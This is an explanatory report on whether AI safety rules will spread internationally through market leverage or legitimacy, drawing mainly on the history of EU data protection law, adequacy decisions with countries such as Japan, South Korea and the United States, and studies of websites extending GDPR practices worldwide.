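# Whether AI safety rules will spread through market leverage or through legitimacy

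## How a rule spreads from one country to others

Sweden enacted the first national data protection law in 1973. Such laws govern how companies and public bodies collect, use and share information about identifiable people, and they usually give those people a right to see what an organisation holds about them. In *172 countries with data privacy laws*, the Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 172 countries that had one by March 2025. Many of these laws resemble Europe's, and the resemblance predates the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2012, when the European Commission had just proposed the GDPR, 32 of 39 data protection regimes outside Europe were already very similar to the EU directive then in force, according to a tally by Greenleaf in *The European model*, from CNIL, the French data protection authority.

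Both pressure and persuasion could explain this. The EU restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that protect it poorly, and few multinational companies can afford to lose their European customers, so a foreign government or company may adopt European rules to keep doing business with Europe. It may also adopt them because it shares Europe's concerns and thinks the rules address them well. CEPA, a Washington think tank that maps laws modelled on the GDPR, gives both reasons. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a think tank critical of EU technology rules, argues that other countries adopt European rules without a meaningful say in them. In *Global Data Privacy* (2019), the American law professor Paul Schwartz argued that market power was not enough, because the EU also negotiated with other countries one by one and foreign lawmakers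 found its approach attractive.

Political scientists use the term diffusion when the choices of some governments or companies affect the later choices of others. Market leverage causes diffusion by making access to customers, data or supplies depend on following a rule. Legitimacy is the belief that a rule deserves obedience because of its content, its source or how it was made.

A map of privacy laws would look much the same whether the laws spread through market leverage or legitimacy, but the two causes lead to different forecasts for AI rules. If European privacy rules spread through leverage, Europe's AI rules should reach only companies that need European customers and governments that trade heavily with Europe. Adopters would do little more than market access required, and if a company could cheaply serve Europeans a separate version of its product, the rule might never leave Europe.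 If privacy rules spread mainly through legitimacy, governments with little European trade would adopt the AI rules too, adapt them to local purposes, and perhaps keep them even if the EU loosened its own. For privacy, it is no longer a remote possibility that the EU will loosen its rules. *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory*, from the IAPP, the professional association of privacy officers, reports that the European Commission has proposed significant reforms to the GDPR.

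### The European data protection instruments

Convention 108 is a 1981 treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It binds the states that ratify it, and countries outside Europe may join. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists seven members that had already passed general data protection laws, among them France, West Germany and Sweden. Governments' immediate worry was that their neighbours would block data transfers in the name of privacy, and a common standard removed that excuse. Thirty-five years later the Council of Europe described the convention as the foundation of data protection law in over 40 European countries.

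The Data Protection Directive followed in 1995. A directive obliges each EU member state to pass its own law to a common standard. In *Policy Innovation, Convergence and Divergence*, Lofgren and Webster trace this one to the Commission's discovery in the 1980s that diverging national laws would obstruct the flow of data inside Europe. It therefore had two aims, a market for data processing and the protection of the people whose data changed hands, and some commentators thought from the outset that these were incompatible. Every member state had to set up an independent supervisory authority. Article 25, the provision that mattered most abroad, allowed transfers of personal data out of the EU only to countries with an "adequate level of protection". The Commission decides which countries qualify by issuing adequacy decisions.

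The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. It covers companies with no office in Europe if they offer goods or services to people there or track their behaviour. Organisations must have a lawful ground for processing personal data, assess the impact of high-risk processing beforehand, and report breaches to the supervisory authority. Individuals can take their data elsewhere and, in some circumstances, have it erased. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Bennett (2018), in *The European General Data Protection Regulation*, points out that several of the regulation's tools originated outside Europe. Data protection by design, the duty to build privacy into a system from the start, came largely from Canada, so countries that now copy the GDPR are partly copying ideas that Europe borrowed.

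### What counts as spread

People who say a rule has "gone global" tend to treat four different events as one, though each can happen without the others. The right of access, which lets a person demand a copy of the data a company holds on them, illustrates all four. A second government can enact the same right. An airline can decide to extend the right to customers in a country whose law has not changed. The airline's lawyers can write the right into its privacy policy. And when a passenger asks, the airline's staff can search their databases and send a complete copy.

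Paper compliance means having the law, policy or document that a rule asks for while conduct stays the same. Substantive compliance means a change in conduct of the kind the rule was meant to produce. Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, note that most scholarship on the spread of data protection has followed the laws and left practical compliance aside. That is a serious gap, because a law can exist without doing anything. Bennett surveyed some 120 national statutes in 2018 and called some of them "totally symbolic". Greenleaf's figure of 172 is a count of enactments, so it doesn't show whether conduct changed. Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues read companies' privacy policies and also sent the companies access requests, because lawyers can update a policy, whereas answering a request takes procedures that run through the organisation.

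### The Brussels Effect

The best-known account of how rules spread through pressure comes from the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that EU rules can become the world's rules through markets, without treaties or the cooperation of other states. A shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (2014), sets out five conditions for this to happen.

The regulating power must have a large market. Whether it is large enough depends on how much a given company sells there compared with elsewhere, and on the cost of adapting. European rules on recycling old cars and limiting toxic metals in them hardly affected American carmakers, who sold almost nothing in Europe, but they changed what Korean and Japanese carmakers did.

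The jurisdiction must also have regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the authority to punish or exclude companies that break them. Bradford thought that fast-growing Asian economies would take time to acquire this capacity. The EU itself lacks it in fields that member states have kept for themselves, such as corporate tax.

A regulator's willingness to be strict also matters. When two large markets have different rules, a company that follows the stricter one usually satisfies both, so the stricter rule prevails. Until the 1980s the stricter regulator was often the United States, and European firms adjusted to its consumer and environmental rules.

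The target of the rule must be unable to move away. European consumers stay in Europe, so a company must either serve them on European terms or give them up. But capital can move, so if the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could shift their business to another financial centre.

Those four conditions only ensure that foreign companies obey EU rules inside Europe. For the rules to spread further, companies must do better by selling one version of a product worldwide than by selling a strict version in Europe and a looser one elsewhere. Bradford calls this condition non-divisibility. Splitting a product may be hard to justify for legal, technical or economic reasons. For example, a single production line is cheaper to run, and a single standard protects a global brand.

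When all five conditions hold and companies choose to apply the European rule abroad, Bradford calls the result a de facto Brussels Effect, which requires no change in foreign law. The de jure form occurs when other states enact the rule. In her account, companies bring this about too, because exporters that have already paid to meet the European standard lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors that have not. In her view, neither form involves threats or much enthusiasm, and companies face what she calls "involuntary incentives".

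Privacy fits this sequence less neatly than the theory's fame suggests. Mahieu and colleagues argue that EU privacy rules became strict, meaning backed by a credible will to enforce them, only with the GDPR. Under the earlier directive, the highest maximum fines in the EU were €600,000 in Spain and £500,000 in Britain, and Britain imposed its maximum once. If they are right, companies had little reason to export European privacy practice before 2018, yet most foreign data protection laws already resembled European law by 2012. In that case, something other than company cost-saving must have produced the resemblance. Schwartz draws a similar conclusion from the history of adequacy negotiations, in which the law changed first and companies then followed it.

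Bradford treats treaties, sanctions and trade conditions as separate routes that can operate alongside the Brussels Effect. Other writers apply her term more loosely to any country that passes a privacy law to obtain an adequacy decision. Market leverage is a broader term that covers both companies that follow one rule to save money and governments that legislate to keep data flowing.

### Sorting the causes

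In 1992, long before Bradford, Colin Bennett, the Canadian political scientist who wrote the 2018 article on the GDPR, compared privacy laws in several Western countries and proposed five reasons why they had converged. Li and Chen (2024) summarise them in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*. Technological determinism means that the same machines pose the same problems everywhere and so lead to similar laws. Emulation means adopting another country's law. In elite networking, a cross-border community of experts who know one another comes to agree. Harmonisation happens through international organisations, and penetration is one state forcing another to conform. Two decades after Bennett, Greenleaf added the economic force of multinational companies, especially large technology firms.

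The table arranges the main routes under the two headings.

| Route | Heading | What moves the adopter | Place in the older lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on data flows | Leverage | Losing European data or trade would cost too much | Bennett's penetration |
| Company cost-saving | Leverage | One system for all countries is cheaper than several | Greenleaf's economic force |
| Emulation | Legitimacy | Respected or similar countries have the rule | Bennett's emulation and elite networking |
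| Local demand | Legitimacy | Courts, campaigners, businesses, voters or officials at home want it | Closest to Bennett's technological determinism |
| Joint rule-making | Legitimacy | The adopter had a part in writing the rule | Bennett's harmonisation |

This classification is imperfect in several ways. Local demand does not count as diffusion if the country would have passed the same law without European influence. It belongs under legitimacy only to the extent that campaigners and judges present the foreign rule as worth adopting. Emulation also differs from learning, in which a government first examines how the rule worked elsewhere, but readers can seldom tell from a country's laws which of the two occurred.

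Convention 108 is harder to classify. Bennett (2020), in *The Modernized Convention on Personal Data Protection*, contrasts its voluntary character with the GDPR's adequacy mechanism, which seeks to impose standards. That would place the convention firmly under joint rule-making. But Greenleaf (2018), in *‘Modernised’ Data Protection Convention 108 and the GDPR*, expects that joining it helps a country's application for adequacy, and ITIF says the EU encourages countries to use it as a stepping stone to GDPR-style law. A government may therefore sign because it supports the principles, because it wants the trade benefits, or for both reasons.

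China's case shows that a state can copy a foreign rule without believing in it or having much trade at stake. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 closely follows the GDPR's structure and principles. Li and Chen find that few of the usual explanations hold. China exports few digital services to the EU, and its state surveillance is so extensive that an adequacy decision is out of reach. Google and Facebook had left the Chinese market, so they were in no position to lobby for alignment. On this reading, the drafters borrowed from the GDPR because it was a mature text that saved them time, and because its reputation helped get the law passed at home. Li and Chen expect China to enforce the law for different ends. This is still a kind of legitimacy, since the borrowing works only because others respect the GDPR, but the borrower need not share that respect.

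A government's motives for copying a rule are hard to observe, but indirect evidence is easier to find and sometimes favors one explanation over the other. A government with little European business to protect probably did not legislate for access to the European market. If it also copied provisions that constrain it, such as an independent authority with power over its own ministries, it was probably not copying only for show, although an adequacy decision can also require such an authority.

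### The AI safety rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and applied in stages, sets duties for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose AI models. The high-risk duties, which have yet to take effect, cover uses such as medical devices, hiring and credit scoring. They require providers to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and show that a system is accurate and secure before they sell it. General-purpose models can do many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. All developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

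In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the Act, then still a draft, would spread abroad as the GDPR had. They thought both forms of the Brussels Effect likely for parts of it. Their routes for the de jure form involve both legitimacy and market leverage, since governments may think the European blueprint good, encounter it in international negotiations, follow companies that already comply, or respond to trade rules. The de facto form depended largely on what they call early forking, where meeting the European rule means changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two versions side by side. The expense of doing so favours one version for everyone. A label on AI-generated images, by contrast, costs little to show in one country and hide in another. The draft they studied had no specific duties for general-purpose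 models, which the EU added later, so their forecast bears only indirectly on the part of the Act closest to AI safety.

Published safety frameworks began as company policy. They set out which dangerous abilities a frontier developer (a company training models at or near the highest level of capability) will test for, what safeguards it will add when a model shows them, and when it will hold a model back. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. No law required this at the time, so access to the European market is a poor explanation for how the practice began, though the prospect of regulation may have encouraged it.

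US state laws then made part of that practice mandatory. In September 2025 California enacted a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York passed its own frontier-model law that December. Bradford took her idea from an earlier example of California's influence, the "California Effect", the tendency of American manufacturers to follow the state's strict consumer and environmental standards nationwide. Several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, so the state can regulate them as resident companies as well as through its market.

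## Adequacy decisions and the laws changed to obtain them

The EU's control over exports of personal data is the most direct form of market leverage in privacy law. A European company may send personal data abroad only under certain conditions, and a foreign government can remove most of those conditions for its companies by persuading the European Commission to issue an adequacy decision. Several governments changed their laws while seeking one, so we can compare what the EU wanted with what each country did.

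### From the ban to the decision

Before the 1995 Data Protection Directive, many European countries allowed personal data to be sent only to countries with protection "equivalent" to their own. Schwartz describes the Directive as a compromise that kept equivalence as the standard inside the EU but asked other countries only for "adequate" protection. From the start, Article 25 also authorised the Commission to negotiate with countries that fell short.

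The difference between the two standards later shrank. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that "adequate" means "essentially equivalent" to EU protection. The GDPR kept the ban, and its Article 45 lists what the Commission must examine. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) sorts the list into three groups. The first is the country's laws and its respect for human rights, including how easily the government can access personal data and whether people can challenge that access. The second is whether an independent authority enforces the rules, and the third is the country's international commitments, such as membership of Convention 108. The foreign law need not copy European wording, because the test concerns its effect.

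A government usually starts the process by asking for a decision. Commission officials then study its law and negotiate over the gaps they find. Outsiders see little of this stage, and neither the directive nor the GDPR describes it, so Saluste (2025) interviewed the officials for *Cross-Border ‘Data Adequacy’ Frameworks under GATS Article VII*. They said that when a country's own law is not enough, they can combine it with other legal tools to reach a decision. The public did not know that countries other than the United States had this option, because the Commission had discussed it only with governments already in talks. A government that had read only the regulation would therefore underestimate how much room it had to bargain.

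Once the two sides agree, the rest is formal. The Commission publishes a draft decision and consults the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the national data protection authorities. The Commission need not follow the board's opinion. Representatives of the member states then vote, and the Commission adopts the decision. These steps took less than five months for Brazil. The Commission published its draft on 5 September 2025, the board gave its opinion on 4 November, and the Commission adopted the decision on 26 January 2026. The talks beforehand take much longer, and Japan needed a year and a half to reach an agreement in principle.

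The Commission must review each adequacy decision at least every four years, and it may amend, suspend or repeal it. The Court of Justice can also annul a decision. A case can reach the court when someone complains to a national data protection authority and a national judge refers the question. Challengers can also sue for annulment directly in the EU's General Court. The Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner Max Schrems used the complaint route to bring down two decisions, both for the United States.

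### Who has a decision

As of December 2026, sixteen countries and territories and one international organisation hold an adequacy decision.

| Year of decision | Recipient | Limits on scope |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Switzerland | |
| 2001 | Canada | Commercial organisations under the federal private-sector privacy law |
| 2003 | Argentina, Guernsey | |
| 2004 | Isle of Man | |
| 2008 | Jersey | |
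| 2010 | Faroe Islands, Andorra | |
| 2011 | Israel | |
| 2012 | Uruguay, New Zealand | |
| 2019 | Japan | |
| 2021 | United Kingdom, South Korea | The UK also has a decision for law enforcement data |
| 2023 | United States | Companies that certify to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework |
| 2025 | European Patent Organisation | |
| 2026 | Brazil | |

The European Commission renewed both British decisions in December 2025, according to its *Adequacy decisions* page. Seven of the sixteen countries and territories with adequacy decisions are European neighbours. The other nine, in the rest of the world, are few compared with the 172 countries that have data privacy laws.

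Kenya may be the next country to receive an adequacy decision. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two sides had finished technical negotiations after two years, though neither had yet adopted a decision. Kenya would be the first African country with a mutual arrangement. Its government's stated reasons are commercial. It hopes to attract European firms that outsource customer service and other office work, and to add to its existing trade agreement with the EU.

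### What a company must do without a decision

A company in a country without an adequacy decision can still receive European data, but it needs another legal basis. The most common is standard contractual clauses, a template that the European Commission has approved. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations* explains that the European sender and the foreign recipient both sign the clauses, and that the people whose data they transfer can enforce the clauses against either company. The sender must also assess whether the recipient's national law, especially its surveillance law, would undermine the contract.

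A multinational can instead write binding corporate rules, an internal code that governs transfers within the group and that European regulators must approve. The GDPR also allows some transfers without either safeguard, for example when a person has explicitly consented. Regulators read these exceptions narrowly, so an advertising company that continuously sends data abroad could not rely on them.

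According to *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023), this may require companies to hire data specialists, map where their data goes and pay outside auditors. They must also draft new clauses whenever their processing changes. Many of these costs are fixed, so they weigh more heavily on small firms.

Schwartz calls the EU's ability to stop exports a "data embargo power". For most countries, though, lacking an adequacy decision works more like a tariff, making European business more expensive without ending it. A country that sells few data services to Europe can reasonably conclude that a decision isn't worth changing its laws for.

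### What four countries changed

Canada acted first, passing the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act in April 2000, eighteen months after the directive took effect. It was the country's first federal privacy law for private companies, and the Commission recognised it in December 2001. The timing suggests that the European ban mattered, though Parliament also wanted to make people more willing to buy things online. The law's content came from Canada. Parliament attached to it a voluntary code that Canadian businesses, consumer groups and officials had agreed in 1996 through the national standards body.

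Japan moved much further. In 2014 Greenleaf dismissed its data protection system as "ritual observances", with little sign that anyone enforced it. A year later Japan amended its main privacy law. According to Schwartz, the changes included a broader definition of sensitive data, stronger individual rights, tighter limits on passing data to third parties, and more enforcement powers for the regulator. Japan also adopted its own restrictions on sending personal data abroad. These amendments protected everyone whose data Japanese companies held, and came before formal talks with the EU began in January 2017.

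The talks then led the Japanese regulator to issue the Supplementary Rules, which are legally binding on companies. Several of them protect only data that arrives from the EU. Japanese law did not count trade union membership or sexual orientation as sensitive, but the rules require companies to treat both as sensitive when the data comes from the EU. Companies may treat EU data as anonymous only if nobody can reverse the anonymization, a stricter test than the ordinary Japanese definition. The Japanese government also gave written assurances about how its police and security agencies would use personal data.

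The Supplementary Rules are what one would expect from leverage, since Japan gave the EU what it needed to protect Europeans and did not extend the same protection to its own citizens. The 2015 amendments are harder to interpret. Japan may have passed them to prepare for the talks or to strengthen a weak law for domestic reasons, and the sequence of events is consistent with both. Trade was certainly part of the later negotiation. On 17 July 2018 the two sides announced their agreement on data and signed a large trade deal. In January 2019 they adopted the first mutual adequacy decisions.

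South Korea passed a strict Personal Information Protection Act in 2011, but several ministries shared its enforcement, and the data protection commission had little power of its own. Two attempts to obtain an adequacy decision stalled for this reason. In 2020 the National Assembly made the commission an independent government agency with powers to investigate and punish, and the European Commission issued its decision in December 2021. Of the four cases, this is the closest match between an item on the EU's list and a change in national law. Korean companies also stood to gain from the reform, because the same package made it easier to use pseudonymised data for research and statistics.

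South Korea kept strengthening its privacy law after the adequacy decision. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB, commenting on the first review of the decision, welcomed several later amendments. Koreans can now withdraw consent, ask a company to stop processing their data, and refuse a significant automated decision or demand an explanation of it, including when an AI system made the decision. The regulator can also impose stronger sanctions. A government interested only in keeping its access could have left the law as it stood in 2021. Periodic review gives a country a reason not to weaken its rules, but it explains less well why a country would add new rights for its citizens.

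Brazil passed a general data protection law in 2018, seven years before the Commission published its draft adequacy decision. The new regulator was first part of the president's office and became a separate agency in 2022. Kanstinger (2026), in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*, notes that the board found Brazil's framework closely aligned with the GDPR. Brazil's regulator recognised the EU at the same time as the EU recognised Brazil. According to Duball, in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, the decision formed part of a broader trade partnership between the EU and several Latin American countries. Access to European data may have encouraged Brazil to keep to the European model and strengthen its regulator, but a decision that came so much later does little to explain why Brazil passed the law.

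### The United States

The United States has never had a general federal privacy law, yet the Commission has approved transfers to it three times. According to Schwartz, the United States has never formally applied for an adequacy finding on its law as a whole, because everyone understood that the EU would refuse. It negotiated a special scheme for companies instead.

The first, Safe Harbor, which the Commission approved in July 2000, let American companies certify that they followed seven privacy principles, covering matters such as telling people how a company used their data and letting them see it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, could punish companies that broke this promise. About 4,500 firms signed up. The Court of Justice struck the scheme down in October 2015 because it did not sufficiently limit American authorities' access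 to Europeans' data. Companies had a few months to switch to contractual clauses or binding corporate rules.

The two governments replaced it in 2016 with Privacy Shield, which had more detailed duties and new ways for Europeans to complain. About 5,300 firms joined. In July 2020 the court annulled the decision approving Privacy Shield as well, ruling that American surveillance powers were disproportionate and that Europeans had too little chance of redress.

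The United States responded with an executive order rather than legislation. The order, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2022, limited intelligence gathering and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from abroad. The Commission approved the current EU-US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023, and more than 3,700 organisations now take part.

In September 2025, the General Court upheld the Commission's decision on the framework against a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which has not yet ruled.

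A more serious threat came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. EU treaty law requires independent supervision of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the independent FTC. The group also points out that the review court sits inside the Justice Department and gets its independence from an executive order that any president can change. It wants the Commission to withdraw the decision.

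The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the framework. As of November, officials on both sides were playing down the problem. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the American official in charge saw no practical effect, since the FTC can still punish companies that break their commitments. A Commission official said the assessment was continuing and the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the arrangement, not government access to data. Schrems is preparing another lawsuit.

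Over 26 years, European pressure has changed American practice in narrow ways. Companies made enforceable promises, and the government accepted some limits on surveillance and a body to hear complaints. Congress never passed a general privacy law to satisfy Europe. The United States could hold out for a special arrangement partly because losing the data flow would also hurt Europe, whose companies store much of their data with American cloud providers. Digital trade between the two was worth $264 billion in 2020.

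### What a decision is worth

The strength of the EU's leverage depends on how much trade an adequacy decision brings. Ferracane and colleagues estimate this with a gravity model, a standard tool that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the obstacles between them. They tested whether a country traded more with the EU after a decision than the model would otherwise predict, controlling for other trade and data agreements. Because digital trade has no official definition, they used four. The narrowest covers computer hardware and core digital services, and the broadest also includes finance, hotels, health and education.

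They found that an adequacy decision was associated with a 6% to 14% rise in digital trade, equivalent to cutting trade costs by up to 9%. They also compared trade in the five years before and after each decision. Recipients' trade was not growing unusually fast beforehand, which makes it less likely that the Commission had chosen countries whose trade was already growing quickly.

But the statistically significant results come from the American arrangements. The EU and the United States dominate digital trade, so the average is weak evidence of the direct gain for a smaller country. The data also end in 2018, before the decisions for Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

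Smaller countries may gain indirectly. Ferracane and colleagues found that countries with an adequacy decision traded more with each other as well as with the EU, and that about 7% of digital trade, measured by value added, shifted towards this group. A possible reason is that an American firm handling European data can outsource the work more cheaply to a country with a decision, because the transfer needs no extra safeguards. The researchers also compared Argentina and New Zealand each with a mix of similar economies that had no decision, and both did better. Argentina gained more, mostly through trade with the United States, while New Zealand's gain came from trade with other members of the group.

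These figures support Kenya's hopes for its outsourcing industry, but they also suggest that the gain is modest. A rise of around 10% in one category of trade could persuade a government to add some rules or strengthen a regulator, especially if it already has a privacy law. It is a weak reason to write a new law covering every domestic business and ministry, unless the country sells a lot of digital services to Europe.

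### Bargaining and pressure

The American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in 2006 that Europe had in effect become the world's privacy legislator, because its market was too large for companies to abandon and it cared more about privacy than other powers did. Schwartz tested this view and Bradford's against the Japanese and American cases and concluded that unilateral power was the wrong description. The EU bargained with each country and accepted different solutions. Japan offered a national law with additional rules, and the United States offered a voluntary scheme for companies. The EU also did not act as a single power, since the Commission negotiated deals that the court could strike down.

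Schwartz attributes the wider spread of European privacy law to its appeal and convenience. By 2018 even the heads of Apple and Microsoft were calling privacy a fundamental human right, as Europeans do. The European model was also easy to copy, because one general law covers both government and business. The EU had chosen that form to harmonise its members' laws, without intending to export it.

This account is compatible with leverage, and Schwartz accepts that the adequacy requirement gave the EU a good deal of it. The EU was willing to accept different legal forms, but Japan might not have written special rules for European data, and the United States might not have created a review court for foreigners, if the EU had been unable to restrict transfers. Because both countries were negotiating for access, leverage should be most visible in their cases. Those cases don't explain why dozens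 of other governments passed similar laws without obtaining a decision.

The bargaining also changed what the EU was willing to accept. *EU adequacy assessments* (2025), an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, examines successful and unsuccessful assessments under the directive and the GDPR. It concludes that the Commission used to take trade into account and so approved some countries whose protection fell short of EU standards. The criteria have since become stricter, but the Commission still applies them inconsistently, and the conflict over mass surveillance remains unresolved.

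An adequacy decision is therefore weaker evidence of European-level protection than the legal test implies. In January 2024 the Commission reviewed the eleven surviving decisions from the directive era and kept all of them. Israel had issued regulations the year before to give extra protection to data from Europe, much as Japan had done in its Supplementary Rules.

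## Companies that apply the strictest rule everywhere

A company can apply European rules to people outside Europe without waiting for any government. In the spring of 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies to meet it and applied them worldwide, including to Americans, whom the regulation did not protect. Bradford and others attributed this to the Brussels Effect, reasoning that one strict standard costs an online company less than two. Researchers have since tested this idea on samples ranging from 35 companies to more than 110,000 websites, and their results seem at first to conflict.

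### One version or two

Suppose a company must follow the GDPR for its European users and has to decide how to treat everyone else. Let F be the yearly cost of running a separate version for the EU, which includes working out where each user is, keeping two sets of data practices and training staff in both. Let c be the net yearly cost of giving one user elsewhere the strict protection, and let N be the number of those users. One version for everyone is cheaper when

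F > cN.

The company can also leave the EU. P is its yearly profit from European users after the cost of complying in Europe, but before it pays either F or cN. If P is smaller than both, the company does better to block European users and keep its old practices. If, for illustration, F is €2 million and c is €0.50, then F and cN are equal at 4 million users outside the EU. Three companies with these costs could make three different choices, depending on N and P.

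| | Users outside the EU (N) | Cost of one version (cN) | Cost of a separate version (F) | Profit from EU users (P) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 million | €0.5 million | €2 million | €3 million | One strict version |
| Company B | 40 million | €20 million | €2 million | €30 million | Separate EU version |
| Company C | 40 million | €20 million | €2 million | €1 million | Leave the EU |

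In *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter used a comparison of this kind to make two predictions. Small companies should be more likely than large ones to apply the strict rule everywhere, because they have fewer users outside Europe to protect. Among companies of similar size, those that do a larger share of their business in Europe should be more likely to apply it everywhere.

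Only costs that grow with the number of users count towards c. Once a company has built a tool that lets Europeans download their data, letting an Australian use it costs almost nothing. The net cost can even be negative if people outside Europe prefer a service that protects them better. Frankenreiter calls extending the rule for this reason voluntary compliance. He separates it from the cost-driven form of the Brussels Effect because the company is responding to demand and would do the same if two versions cost no more than one.

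Both F and c vary from rule to rule within the same company. F tends to be high for rules about how a product is built, which is why Siegmann and Anderljung put so much weight on early forking in their forecast for the AI Act. F is low for a legal right that a company can restrict to Europeans with one sentence in its terms. Technology has also reduced F online, because websites can estimate a visitor's country from the internet connection, and many already adjust their content by country.

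### Why advertising raises the cost

Services funded by advertising have a high c. A web page usually loads material from other companies' servers, such as adverts, videos and tools that count visitors. As Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) explain in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, each of those servers can record the visitor's internet address and leave a cookie. A cookie is a small file that lets the server recognise the same browser later, even on other sites that use the same service. Advertisers and advertising networks use the combined records to predict how much a visitor is worth to them, and that prediction affects what they will pay to show the visitor an advert.

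European law requires a site to obtain consent for most tracking of this kind, and a user who refuses brings in less money every year. Suppose a site earns €10 a year from each user, half of its users refuse tracking, and an untracked user brings in 40% less. Then c is €2, and a company with 40 million users outside the EU would lose €80 million a year by applying the rule to them. Almost any separate version would cost less. A subscription service loses no such income, so its c is mainly staff time. Miller (2025), comparing American and European privacy rules, describes online services as increasingly reliant on personal data for advertising revenue, which suggests that c is rising for many of them.

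By this reasoning, Google and Facebook should have been among the last companies to adopt strict rules worldwide. Part of the explanation may be that a company can extend a privacy policy without extending every practice behind it. In April 2018, Facebook said it would use facial recognition only for people who turned the feature on. Europeans did have to turn it on, but a later US government complaint alleged that Facebook had switched it on automatically for many Americans. Facebook settled that and other allegations with the FTC for $5 billion in 2019.

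### What websites load

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of the Brussels Effect in privacy. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, they followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains that each home page contacted as it loaded, about 15 on average. They grouped the sites by the owner's location and by whether the site had an EU audience, inferred from its web address, language and traffic. They then estimated how much that number fell when the GDPR took effect, allowing for each group's earlier trend.

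| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Sites | Change in outside domains | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | EU | Yes | 21,527 | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | 7,600 | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes, for users in the EU | 12,973 | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Elsewhere | No | 68,567 | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites with no connection to Europe therefore changed too, though not by much. A fall of 2.2% from 15 domains is equivalent to roughly one site in three dropping a single domain. Foreign sites with European audiences may offer a better test. The project that collected the data visited every site from California, and the GDPR protects only these sites' European users, so the sites were contacting fewer outside companies even for a visitor the law did not cover. Peukert and colleagues checked this against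 a second dataset, recorded by a browser add-on, and found declines for both EU and US users.

The researchers are cautious about the cause because the regulation could have affected almost any website, which left them no unaffected group for comparison. As a partial substitute, they looked at piracy sites, which they expected to ignore the regulation, and found no significant change.

The reduction did not last among sites that the GDPR does not cover. By mid-November 2018 they were contacting more outside domains than before the regulation took effect. Their use of domains that set cookies returned to its earlier level, then fell again in October, around when Apple and Mozilla released browsers that blocked more tracking. If one strict version had saved these sites money, they would have had little reason to reverse the change.

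Caution better explains a short retreat. In mid-2018 many foreign companies could not tell whether the regulation covered them, and a site could share liability for violations by outside companies it used. Peukert and colleagues suggest two motives besides cost. A site may want to be ready to serve Europeans later, or its owner may expect a similar law at home.

Less popular sites accounted for most of the change. Among foreign sites with European audiences, those in the world's thousand most visited cut their outside connections by only about 1%. This matches the prediction that companies with fewer users are more likely to apply the strict rule everywhere.

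### What privacy policies promise

Frankenreiter instead studied what companies promise, using weekly copies of 693 websites' privacy policies from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were among the most visited in the United States and had owners outside the EU, and the other 336 served Germany or Britain. A policy is reasonable evidence of what a company does, because the FTC can punish a company that breaks its published promises, and Frankenreiter's conversations with privacy professionals suggested that companies rarely treat users better than their policies say.

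Between April and July 2018, the average length of privacy policies grew by 17% on American sites and 60% on European sites. Because a longer policy may give Americans nothing new, Frankenreiter used a hand-coded sample of 246 sites, 150 of them American, in which each policy was scored on nine GDPR requirements. Seven were rights, such as the right to have data erased, and two concerned the legal grounds for collecting data.

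The average score of the European sites rose from 1.57 in April 2018 to 6.13 in October. By then the American sites averaged 2.98 for their European users and 1.23 for their American ones. On 58 of the 150 American sites, Europeans had more protection than Americans. Fifty-two sites met most of the requirements for Europeans, but only ten did for Americans.

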